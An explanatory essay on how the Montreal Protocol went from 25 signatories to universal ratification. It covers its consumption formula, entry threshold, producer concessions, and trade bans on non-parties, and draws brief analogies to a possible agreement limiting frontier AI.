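# How the Montreal Protocol grew from a limited core to universal ratification, and what an AI agreement could borrow

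## The ozone treaty and how its membership grew

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 international treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It initially covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans at the time, and halons, which are related compounds containing bromine. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed it on the day it opened for signature. India and China, which together had more than a third of the world's people, did not. The Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) writes in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that it is widely regarded as the most successful environmental treaty ever.

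### What CFCs do to ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. If all the ozone in the atmosphere came down to the surface as a pure gas, it would form a layer about three millimetres thick, according to the Scientific Assessment Panel of the Montreal Protocol, in *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022). That small amount absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a band of ultraviolet radiation that raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, suppresses the immune system and damages crops.

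Manufacturers used CFCs as propellants in spray cans, as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, to blow foam and to clean industrial parts. The molecules are extremely stable and do not dissolve in rain, as LibreTexts' *Ozone Depletion* explains, so they survive the several years it takes them to reach the stratosphere. There the stronger ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Chemistry Student's *Ozone depletion*, a revision page for schools, gives a simplified version of what happens next:

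Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O₃ → Cl + 2O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from one ozone molecule, and the resulting compound destroys another. The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can start again. The real chemistry includes other routes besides these two reactions. Bromine from halons behaves in much the same way.

Where the gas escapes makes little difference. Most of these compounds undergo little or no chemical loss in the lower atmosphere, according to *Twenty Questions* (2022), an edition of the same assessment from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). They accumulate until the air carries them upward, and they then deplete ozone across the whole globe, most severely over the poles. Their chlorine and bromine can stay in the atmosphere for decades to centuries, according to NASA and NOAA findings reported in IT-Online's *2025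 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). A country that gives up CFCs therefore pays the whole cost of doing so but shares the benefit with every other country, including those that still use them. If enough countries carry on using CFCs, the sacrifice of the others achieves little, so the number and size of the states inside the treaty mattered a great deal.

### A framework first, then limits

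Scientists found in the mid-1970s that these gases could deplete the ozone layer. Governments answered in two steps.

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, of 22 March 1985, is a framework treaty that sets a common aim and the means of pursuing it but leaves numerical limits for later. It obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, to cooperate in research and to exchange information (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1990). An annex lists CFC-11 and CFC-12, two of the main commercial CFCs, among the substances thought able to alter the layer, but no article limits them.

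Article 8 of the Convention allows its parties to adopt further treaties under it, called protocols. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* uses the Montreal Protocol as an example of a protocol with specific obligations that carry out the general objectives of an earlier framework convention. The two treaties are legally separate. A state can join the Convention alone, but it cannot join the Protocol unless it also joins the Convention. China became a party to the Convention in September 1989, which gave it a place in the ozone talks but no duty to cut anything. It joined the Protocol 21 months later.

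Dates of joining need care because several different acts can look like joining. A state that signs a treaty of this kind shows willingness to continue toward ratification and must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the terms. It binds itself later by ratifying, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. (Some states call this step acceptance or approval, with the same legal effect.) A state that did not sign can instead accede to a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed, and is equally bound. In either case the state deposits a written instrument with the treaty's depositary, here the UN Secretary-General. For a state joining the Protocol after it took effect, the obligations begin on the ninetieth day after that deposit.

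Signing the Protocol did not make a country a party to it. Senegal signed on the first day but did not ratify until May 1993, and for those five and a half years it was a non-party under the treaty's trade rules. China never signed, but it acceded and was fully bound by the Protocol from September 1991.

Two other clauses prevented states from joining on easier terms. Article 18 forbids reservations, which let a state exempt itself from parts of a treaty. Article 17 requires a state that joins late to meet immediately whatever obligations the founding members already face, so a country could not get later deadlines by waiting to join. Article 5 made an exception to the Article 17 rule for developing countries.

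### What the parties promised in 1987

The original commitments were modest. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces them. Each party had to hold its consumption of five CFCs at or below its 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The parties could cancel the last step by a two-thirds majority vote, if that majority also accounted for two-thirds of their combined consumption. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze at 1986 levels from the start of 1992. The preamble gave elimination as the ultimate objective, but the schedule required no cut deeper than 50 per cent.

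Similar limits applied to production, but a party could exceed its limit by 10 per cent of the 1986 level (15 per cent at the final stage) to supply developing countries inside the treaty or to let parties concentrate manufacture in fewer plants.

"Consumption" has a technical meaning here:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A party calculates this in weighted tonnes, separately for CFCs and for halons. It multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by a weight for its power to deplete ozone, with CFC-11 set at 1, and adds up the results. In the 1987 text, the weights run from 0.6 for CFC-115 to 10 for halon-1301.

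Take an invented country with these figures for CFCs in 1986:

| Activity | Tonnes | Weight | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of CFC-11 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Imports of CFC-113 | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Exports of CFC-11 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |

The country's consumption is 1,000 + 400 − 200 = 1,200 weighted tonnes. The freeze holds it at 1,200, the 80 per cent limit allows 960, and the 50 per cent limit allows 600. To cut the 240 weighted tonnes needed to reach 960, it could give up 240 tonnes of CFC-11, 300 tonnes of CFC-113, or a mixture of the two. The treaty lets the government choose, so it can start with the uses that are cheapest to replace. If the country also imported 100 tonnes of halon-1211, which has a weight of 3, its halon consumption would be 300 weighted tonnes. Halons have a separate limit, so cutting CFCs faster would not let it consume more of them.

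The formula measures supply to a national market, regardless of when the gas escapes. A tonne of CFC counts in the year a country makes or imports it, even if it sits in building insulation for decades. The definition also excludes chemicals inside finished goods, so an imported refrigerator adds nothing to the importer's total. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from its total. If the 200 tonnes in the example had gone to a non-party under that rule, the total would have been 1,400 weighted tonnes instead of 1,200.

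### From 25 signatures to 198 parties

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September 1987 | 24 states and the European Community sign the Protocol |
| 1 January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force |
| June 1990 | Parties meeting in London amend the treaty and agree to create a fund for developing countries |
| 14 June 1991 | China accedes |
| 19 June 1992 | India accedes |
| 16 September 2009 | Timor-Leste accedes, which completes universal ratification |

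The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* lists the United States, Japan and most of the large western European economies among the first-day signatories, along with developing countries such as Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Panama, Senegal, Togo and Venezuela. The largest developing countries did not sign that day. The Soviet Union signed that December. When signature closed a year after Montreal, the treaty had 46 signatories, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*.

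China and India both joined within two years of the London meeting, but the timing alone doesn't show whether they joined because of the funding offered there. The parties' ban on importing controlled substances from non-parties was due by 1 January 1990, only months before the meeting, so the penalty for staying out came at almost the same time as the reward for joining.

Timor-Leste acceded exactly 22 years after the first signatures. Its accession made the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol the first treaties in UN history to achieve universal ratification, according to the treaty secretariat's *Status of Ratification*. "Ratification" here includes accession, which is how most of the later members joined. At that point the treaties had 196 parties, and South Sudan in 2012 and Palestine in 2019 brought the total to 198. That exceeds the UN's 193 members because it also includes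 the European Union, the Holy See, the Cook Islands, Niue and Palestine.

Full membership matters only if the treaty's limits work, and by the best available measures they have. At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, which services the treaty, put the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 per cent. WMO reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared. The size of the hole in any one year is a poorer guide. It was the fifth smallest since 1992 in 2025, then the largest in a decade in 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that a NOAA scientist attributes the change partly to an unusually large polar vortex, the band of winds around Antarctica. It also reports that researchers expect the hole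 to recover by the 2070s.

### The tools that brought countries in

Four measures were meant to encourage countries to join. The entry threshold kept the Protocol from taking effect until at least eleven states or regional organisations had joined, together accounting for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances. Article 4 barred parties from buying these substances from non-parties, and later from selling to them. The delayed schedule gave developing countries with annual consumption below 0.3 kilograms per head an extra ten years to meet each limit. The Multilateral Fund, which came out of the London meeting, pays those countries the agreed incremental cost of complying, meaning the cost beyond what they would spend if they kept using the old chemicals. The 1987 text contained the first three measures but, instead of the fund, only a general promise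 to "facilitate" aid.

These devices interest people who design AI agreements because the membership problem looks similar. If several governments agreed to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, they would worry that a rival outside the agreement would carry on and profit from their restraint. Countries without such systems would ask why they should accept limits on a technology whose gains had gone to others. The Protocol is a rare treaty with real limits that began without some of the most important countries and eventually included them all.

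The extent of the likeness is much less certain. A customs officer can weigh a cylinder of CFC-12, and industry developed substitutes that did the same jobs. AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement, and a government that gives up its most powerful systems may have nothing comparable to replace them.

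## How the first members were assembled

### The entry threshold

Article 16 set two conditions for the Protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989. At least eleven members, together accounting for at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption, had to join, and the Vienna Convention, which needed twenty ratifications of its own, had to be in force. If governments met these conditions after that date, the Protocol would take effect on the ninetieth day after they had met them all.

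The consumption condition let a government ratify early without the risk of cutting almost alone. The United States, which consumed about 28 per cent of the world total, deposited its instrument in April 1988. If eleven ratifications had been enough, the requirement could have been met on 17 October, when Luxembourg and Portugal deposited theirs. The members at that point had about 43 per cent of world consumption, so the US would have accounted for roughly two-thirds of the consumption under control, with the Soviet Union and most of western Europe still outside. The consumption condition limited the US share at the start to about 42 per cent.

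The benefit to the ozone layer depended on the same condition. If only the US halved its consumption, world consumption would fall by 14 per cent. If states with exactly two-thirds of world consumption halved theirs, the fall would be 33 per cent. Both figures assume that outsiders don't increase their own use, which the protocol left to the trade bans rather than Article 16 to ensure.

The condition also gave the largest consumers a joint veto, because any group with more than a third of world consumption could keep the treaty from entering into force. The *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991), from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which convened the negotiations, puts the United States at 28.2 per cent of 1986 consumption, the European Community at 27.1, Japan at 11.3 and the Soviet Union at 10.8, although the Soviet figure is for 1990. On these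 figures, none of the four could block the treaty alone, but the United States or the Community could do so with any one of the others.

| Staying out | Share held by everyone else | Could the treaty start? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.8% | Yes, if nearly all the others joined |
| European Community | 72.9% | Yes, if nearly all the others joined |
| United States and Japan | 60.5% | No |
| European Community and Japan | 61.6% | No |
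| Japan and the Soviet Union | 77.9% | Yes |
| All developing countries | about 88% | Yes |

No single member could block the treaty alone, but the US or the Community could do so with one large partner, so the terms had to suit both of them. China took part in the Montreal conference and India sent observers, according to the conference's Final Act, but neither country could delay the treaty by staying away.

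The choice of consumption as the measure also mattered. Two months before Montreal, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) still had a provisional threshold of nine ratifications and 60 per cent of world production, which was far more concentrated than consumption. Ten parties, counting the Community as one, accounted for 99 per cent of the 1986 output reported in UNEP's *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption of Substances* (1990). The Community alone made roughly 44 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12, enough to block a 60 per cent threshold for those two chemicals. Its share of all the controlled substances was lower, so it might have fallen just short of a veto under the draft. Under the final text, it would have needed an ally to block entry into force.

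No one could tell whether the treaty had started without a figure for world consumption. In May and June 1988, UNEP sent its own estimates to every country that had not reported, and treated each estimate as correct unless the country objected by 30 August. The *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) puts the resulting total at about 1,140,000 tonnes, without the weights for ozone depletion that the treaty's limits use. Two years later, better data had raised the estimate to 1,172,000 tonnes, a change too small to have affected the outcome. An AI agreement with a threshold based on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, would need a count that governments accepted as readily.

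### Who had joined by the end of 1988

Mexico ratified first, on 31 March 1988. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 30 deposits by the end of that year, including those of the European Community, Egypt, Uganda, Nigeria and Kenya. The early developing members added little to the consumption total. Mexico accounted for 0.7 per cent of world consumption, Egypt for 0.4 and Kenya for 0.01, while Nigeria and Uganda had no data to report. The threshold would have been met without these countries, but their membership showed that the treaty was open to countries at very different stages of development.

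The eleventh ratification arrived in October, but the members' share of world consumption was still too small. It was only about 54 per cent after the Soviet Union deposited its ratification on 10 November. On 16 December the Community and seven of its member states deposited theirs together. If the Community's whole consumption is counted from that day, the share rose to about 81 per cent. UNEP put it at 83 per cent with the last few deposits of the year included.

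The Community had promised at Montreal to ratify the Vienna Convention in time for the Protocol's planned start. It did so with two weeks to spare, and the Protocol entered into force on the first possible day. If the Community had waited until the spring, all the other ratifications would have had no effect in the meantime.

### What the producers got in return

To bring in the big producers, the negotiators wrote several exceptions into Article 2. One of these, Article 2(6), let a party add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 production figure, the baseline for later cuts. According to the treaty text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, a plant had to be under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, provided for in national legislation before January 1987, and complete by the end of 1990. The added output could not raise the country's annual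 consumption above 0.5 kilograms per head.

Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, explains in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that this clause met the needs of the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan already included new plants. The cap is consistent with his account. By its own figures, the Soviet Union consumed a little over 0.4 kilograms of CFCs per head. The US, at about 1.3, and the Community, at about 1, consumed too much to use the clause.

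The clause had a gap. Its limit applied to consumption, which excludes exports, so a country could in principle build the plants and sell the extra output abroad. UNEP acknowledged that this "could appear to be a loophole". Its Executive Director replied that the freeze and later cuts in production still applied, and he invoked the duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose. A working group of government experts accepted his reading. The second part of his reply depends on good faith, though, and the text of the clause stayed the same.

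Article 2(5) helped countries with small chemical industries. A party that made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could transfer production to another party, or receive it, as long as their combined output stayed within their combined limits. Suppose two countries each made 20,000 tonnes. At the 50 per cent stage each could make only 10,000, which might leave both with a half-empty factory. Under Article 2(5), one could close its plant while the other kept making 20,000. This would do no more harm to the ozone layer and would save the firms the cost of running a second plant.

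Governments soon disagreed about how strictly to apply "industrial rationalization", the treaty's term for the wider idea behind this. Several delegations said one country could raise production only if another cut by the same amount. Others wanted to avoid "formal and burdensome" transfer procedures, as long as nobody used the freedom to sell more to non-parties before 1993.

The concession to the Community was Article 2(8), which let its member states meet their consumption limits jointly. If one member had consumed 100,000 tonnes in 1986 and another 10,000, their joint limit would be 55,000 at the 50 per cent stage. The smaller country could stay at 10,000 if the larger came down to 45,000. This suited a common market in which CFCs crossed internal borders freely. The arrangement could operate only if the Community and all its members joined the Protocol, so a single government could block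 it by staying out. That helps to explain the cluster of deposits in December. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, notes that the Community's Council decided to join in October but gave formal approval only after all the members had agreed to ratify.

The large consumers also kept control over later changes. In 1986 the US accounted for about 34 per cent of the founding members' consumption and the Community for about 33. Under the two-thirds rule for cancelling the final cut, the US could just about have blocked a cancellation alone. Tightening the limits under Article 2(9) was a little easier. The parties had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of the consumption. The decision then bound all parties, including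 those that had voted against it.

The US and the Community could together block any tightening, however many small countries wanted it, but neither had enough consumption to block one alone. The July draft had required the support of parties representing 50 per cent of consumption either to cancel the agreed cut or to deepen it. The final text made the cut harder to cancel than to deepen. The parties replaced this weighting in London in 1990, when developing countries had more bargaining power.

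### Why the largest consumers wanted a treaty

The US had already tried acting with only a handful of others. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers had begun to switch before then. Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the companies that reported to the US Chemical Manufacturers Association fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982. By 1987, thirteen years after scientists first raised the alarm, it was back at 806,476, mainly because other countries and other applications were using more, as McDonald records. The US, a large consumer, had made a real sacrifice, but it only delayed the growth in output. The reporting companies did not include Soviet or Chinese producers, so world output was probably above its earlier peak.

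The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless expected the benefits of further American cuts to exceed their cost. According to its estimates, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), carrying out the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. The benefits to Americans would be $1,363 billion if the United States acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries also complied. Most of the estimated benefit came from skin-cancer deaths avoided over more than a century.

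These totals depend heavily on the value given to lives saved in the distant future, but even a tenth of the EPA's figure for the benefit of acting alone would be more than six times the cost. By these estimates, the US had reason to cut CFCs with or without a treaty, and a treaty offered it another $2,212 billion of benefits for the same spending. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which he reports would have cost the US about $325 billion for benefits of about $12 billion. He considers this difference a large part of why the US led on the Montreal Protocol and rejected Kyoto.

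The Europeans saw the costs differently at first. In 1980 the Community had decided to cap its CFC production capacity and cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1976 level. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) shows that the Commission wanted the planned protocol to match these decisions. A cap on capacity would have let firms raise output until their existing plants were running at full capacity. Benedick reports that the US, backed by Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had substitutes ready and stood to gain from a ban.

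The final 50 per cent cut was a compromise that Europe could meet fairly easily. Aerosols accounted for 136,248 of the 259,250 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the Community consumed in 1986, or 53 per cent. Other propellants already existed, so the Community could meet the whole cut for these two chemicals by giving up CFC spray cans. The US could not, because it had already taken that step in 1978. After Montreal, the Community negotiated a voluntary agreement with aerosol producers to reduce their CFC use by 90 per cent by the end of 1990. On the 1986 figures, that alone would cut the Community's consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 47 per cent, eight years before the treaty required a 50 per cent cut.

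For other uses the substitutes were less advanced. HCFC-22, which does less harm to ozone, was already on the market and could replace CFCs in many applications. HFC-134a looked like the best replacement for CFC-12 in car air conditioners, and the British firm ICI had announced plans to build a plant to make it. Japan faced a particular difficulty because nearly half of its CFC shipments in 1986 were CFC-113 for cleaning, much of it used to remove residue from circuit boards and other electronic parts. McDonald warned that American companies could lose jobs and markets if they adopted "the wrong technology, too fast, too soon", or the right one too late. Industry thus could not yet replace CFCs in all their main uses when governments agreed to halve consumption by 1998.

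DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for years before supporting an international limit in 1986. According to Benedick, US producers feared a new round of purely American rules, which would have restricted them but not their foreign competitors. A treaty would bind those competitors too. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, days after an international scientific panel reported that ozone was declining worldwide and that natural causes alone could not explain the loss.

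DuPont supported a limit on CFCs before Montreal, but it decided on a complete phase-out six months afterwards, when both the treaty and the scientific findings had changed its prospects. Because limits were coming for everyone, a firm that developed HFC-134a could expect customers for it. Otherwise, CFC-12 would have remained the cheaper product. This order of events counts against the common claim that the treaty succeeded because industry had already found substitutes.

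### Would they have cut anyway?

If the US gained from cutting even alone, perhaps the treaty changed very little. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this idea on national reductions in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. They started from a standard economic model in which each country divides its income between ozone protection and everything else:

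yᵢ + p·qᵢ = Iᵢ

Here Iᵢ is the country's income, qᵢ is how much it cuts emissions, p is the cost of each unit cut, and yᵢ is what remains for other spending. The country benefits from Q, the total cut by all countries. Acting alone, it cuts until one more unit costs as much as that unit is worth to itself. This outcome, in which each country does the best it can given what the others do, is a Nash equilibrium. Countries that cooperated fully would cut until the cost of one more unit equalled its value to all of them together, which would mean much larger cuts.

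The model also predicts which countries cut most. If countries have the same tastes and face the same costs, every country that contributes ends up with the same amount left for other spending. If that amount is 90, a country with an income of 100 spends 10 on cutting emissions, and one with an income of 150 spends 60. Contributions therefore rise linearly with income. Murdoch and Sandler found a nearly linear relationship between national income and emission cuts, and concluded that the cuts were consistent with Nash behaviour. An earlier version, Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, attributes most of the variation in cuts to income and two measures of national preferences.

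The main objection is to the data. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, Wagner (2009) points out that most of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they overstate the reductions compared with what countries reported to UNEP. He also argues that the method used to fill the gaps tied the cuts to national income. If so, the straight line is partly a product of that method and is weak evidence of how governments behaved.

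Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defend their use of emissions data from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington. They argue that governments could respond only to the information they had, and that this was the dataset available at the time. That is a reasonable defence for beliefs about other countries' emissions. It is weaker for a government's own cuts, which the model is meant to explain, because if those figures are wrong, it makes little difference that people believed them.

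Two other studies reached less sceptical conclusions. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. *Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) examined decisions to ratify, using a statistical model in which one country's choice can depend on others'. It rejected free riding, meaning that it did not find countries holding back to benefit from others' efforts. Murdoch also co-wrote the sceptical paper, but the results of the two papers are compatible, since a government can ratify readily because the treaty requires little more than it already planned to do.

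The sceptical argument is most convincing for the United States, where the EPA's own estimates supported unilateral cuts, and less so for Europe. The Community sold 136,552 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols in 1979 and consumed almost exactly as much in 1986, although cheap alternatives existed throughout. Its total consumption of the two chemicals then rose by 4.7 per cent in 1987, the year it signed the treaty. The 90 per cent aerosol agreement came after that. The treaty may not have been the only cause of the agreement, because the alarming scientific report of March 1988 came between the two, but it's hard to find much voluntary restraint in the European figures before Montreal.

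Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right about the late 1980s, they describe what governments did before most of the treaty's limits applied. Developing countries had no cuts to make in those years, and most had not joined.

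## Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty

The Protocol's limits bound only its parties, so a country that stayed out could keep making CFCs and sell them, or goods containing them, to the countries that were cutting back. Article 4 blocked most of that trade. Its rules were meant to stop production from moving to non-parties and to make staying outside the treaty costly, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries.

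### What Article 4 restricted

The first paragraph of Article 4 gave parties until 1 January 1990, one year after the treaty entered into force, to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties. The ban covered the chemicals in bulk, not those inside finished goods.

Exports were harder to settle, and officials who discussed trade rules in Vienna in February 1987 left them for later, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). The treaty signed that September banned developing countries under Article 5 from exporting controlled substances to non-parties from the start of 1993. Developed countries could still export to non-parties, but from then on they could not subtract those exports when calculating their consumption.

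Suppose a developed country has a limit of 960 weighted tonnes and exports 200. It can still supply 960 tonnes to its own market if the exports go to parties, but only 760 if they go to non-parties. The OECD points out that this gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join. The rule would have done little to restrain a developing country with no cuts to make for ten years, which may be why the negotiators chose an outright ban for that group.

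The London meeting kept the accounting rule and extended the ban to exports from developed countries. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) required every party to ban exports of CFCs and halons to non-parties from 1 January 1993. It also restricted trade in the chemicals it added to the treaty, such as the solvent methyl chloroform, with bans that began in August 1993. A country that had joined the 1987 treaty but not the amendment could still buy CFCs, as the parties confirmed in UNEP's *Decision IV/17A*.

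The third paragraph of Article 4 dealt with products containing controlled substances. The parties had until the start of 1992 to list them. Their list, Annex D, took effect in May 1992 and had six categories:

- air conditioners for cars and trucks
- refrigerators, other air conditioners and heat pumps
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
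- pre-polymers, which are ingredients for making plastics such as foam

Parties that had not objected to the list then had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties. The parties never drew up a similar list for the chemicals added in London. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could start.

The fourth paragraph covered goods made with controlled substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. This was potentially the widest restriction, because manufacturers used CFCs to make products ranging from electronics to frozen food. The treaty gave the parties until January 1994 to decide whether banning these goods was feasible.

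The parties' Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some products, but at great expense. CFC solvents used in electronics left no detectable traces. The panel concluded that the cost of testing would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. According to UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties agreed that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the question at regular intervals.

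The next two paragraphs covered the means of making CFCs. Parties had to "discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for producing or using them. The Vienna draft had offered "ban", "restrict" or "discourage", and the negotiators chose the weakest. In London they added only that parties should do this "to the fullest practicable extent". The rule on public money was firmer, barring parties from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling CFCs or developing substitutes was exempt from both rules.

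A country could also avoid the bans without joining the treaty. Under Article 4(8), a meeting of the parties could exempt a non-party whose data showed that it fully complied with the cuts in Article 2 and with Article 4. To comply with Article 4, the country had to restrict its own trade with other non-parties. The 1987 version let parties import from an exempt country, and the London version also let them export to it.

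As worded, the exemption was less favorable to a developing country than membership. Article 2 sets out the cuts without the ten-year delay, so a developing country would have to meet them earlier as an exempt outsider than as a party. The countries that used the exemption in the early 1990s were mostly waiting for their own ratification paperwork to go through. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from January 1993 until its membership took effect. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* let other non-parties claim a provisional exemption from the export bans if they sent in compliance data by 31 March 1993. UNEP's *Decision V/3* records that Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey asked that autumn for more time to finish ratifying the London Amendment.

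### Keeping production from moving abroad

The limits on consumption already discouraged companies from moving production to non-parties, so the ban on bulk imports had less relocation left to prevent. Because a party's imports counted towards its consumption, CFCs from a new factory in a non-party would have used up the same allowance as CFCs made at home.

Finished goods were the larger gap, because the treaty's definition of consumption leaves them out. Without Article 4(3), a manufacturer could have moved its plant to a non-party, filled its refrigerators with CFC-12 there and shipped them back. The importing country would have met its limit even though the world used just as much CFC-12 as before.

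The OECD found very few documented cases of firms moving to escape the limits. It attributed this to the treaty's wide membership, which the trade bans and the Multilateral Fund both encouraged, so it is hard to tell how much the bans achieved on their own. The product bans were not due until 1993, but a company choosing a factory site in 1990 would have known they were coming and expected the factory to run for many years after the bans began.

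Trade in these goods was changing before the product bans applied. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, according to figures the OECD takes from Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996). Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology increased their exports over the same period. Parties did not yet have to refuse refrigerators from non-parties, so the difference between the two groups of firms probably reflects what foreign buyers wanted, perhaps because they expected the bans.

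### How the bans created a tipping point

A country that imported all its CFCs could lose them sooner by staying out of the treaty than by joining. A developing country that joined could keep importing them during its ten-year delay, while one that stayed out would lose its suppliers inside the treaty in 1993. Few suppliers remained outside it. UNEP's Executive Director told the London meeting that the 60 parties already accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

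The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a country can gain by free riding on an ordinary environmental treaty, however many others have joined. A ban on trade with outsiders changes this because outsiders lose more trade with each new member. While membership is small, a country still does better by staying out, but beyond a certain point it does better by joining. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market left to countries outside the ozone treaty shrank as more countries joined, until those still outside had little choice but to follow.

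Suppose that eleven identical countries all trade with one another, and that giving up CFCs costs a country 10 units and brings every country, including itself, a benefit worth 2. If all eleven join the treaty, each pays 10 and receives 22, so each is better off by 12. Without trade rules, though, none of them joins. A country that stays out still benefits from the others' cuts, and it is 8 better off for not making its own, because it saves 10 and gives up a benefit of only 2.

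Now suppose that members ban trade with outsiders, and that a country loses 2 units for every partner it can no longer trade with. The loss falls on both sides of the ban. If *k* of the other ten countries have joined, then:

cost of joining = 8 + 2(10 − *k*)

cost of staying out = 2*k*

| Other countries inside | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0 | Stay out |
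| 4 | 20 | 8 | Stay out |
| 7 | 14 | 14 | No difference |
| 8 | 12 | 16 | Join |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | Join |

The tipping point is seven members. Once eight countries are inside, the ninth saves 4 by joining, the tenth saves 8 and the last saves 12. A treaty that started with only five members would collapse, because each would have four partners and would do better by leaving. The Protocol's entry-into-force threshold guarded against starting with too few members.

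All this assumes that members would really cut off trade, although doing so hurts them too. In Barrett's account, the threat is credible only if members do better by carrying it out than by dropping it. They may do better if open trade lets production relocate to countries outside the treaty. Suppose that 40 per cent of the members' cuts reappear there as extra output. With eight members, each loses 0.4 × 2 × 8 = 6.4 units of benefit to relocation. Each would lose 6 units by banning trade with the three outsiders, so the ban leaves members slightly better off. With seven members, each loses 5.6 units to relocation but would lose 8 from a ban, so outsiders have no reason to believe the threat.

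The threat of a ban becomes credible at about the same number of members as makes joining worthwhile, but only because of the numbers used in this example. If increases outside the treaty offset 30 per cent of members' cuts, members would not gain from enforcing the ban until there were nine of them. Each member would also prefer to leave enforcement to the others, which is a good reason for the treaty to require all of them to enforce the ban.

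Real countries differ in how much trade they stand to lose. One that makes its own CFCs and sells mainly at home might lose only half a unit for each partner inside the treaty. Even with all ten others inside, it would lose 5 by staying out and 8 by joining, so it would need a payment of more than 3 to join. The OECD similarly concludes that the Protocol's trade bans were not enough for some countries with large domestic markets that could make all the CFCs they needed, and that money was crucial in persuading them.

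The history of the treaty matches the model only in part. In June 1990, six months after the import ban began, a hundred UN members had still not joined. The export ban was still two and a half years away, so most of them could buy CFCs as before. But more than twenty developing countries had joined before the London meeting agreed to create the fund. The meeting's list of parties includes Brazil, Malaysia, Nigeria and Thailand. The OECD is therefore wrong to say that very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined by then. Some of these countries may have been counting on money from the fund, which governments were already negotiating.

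### South Korea and Taiwan

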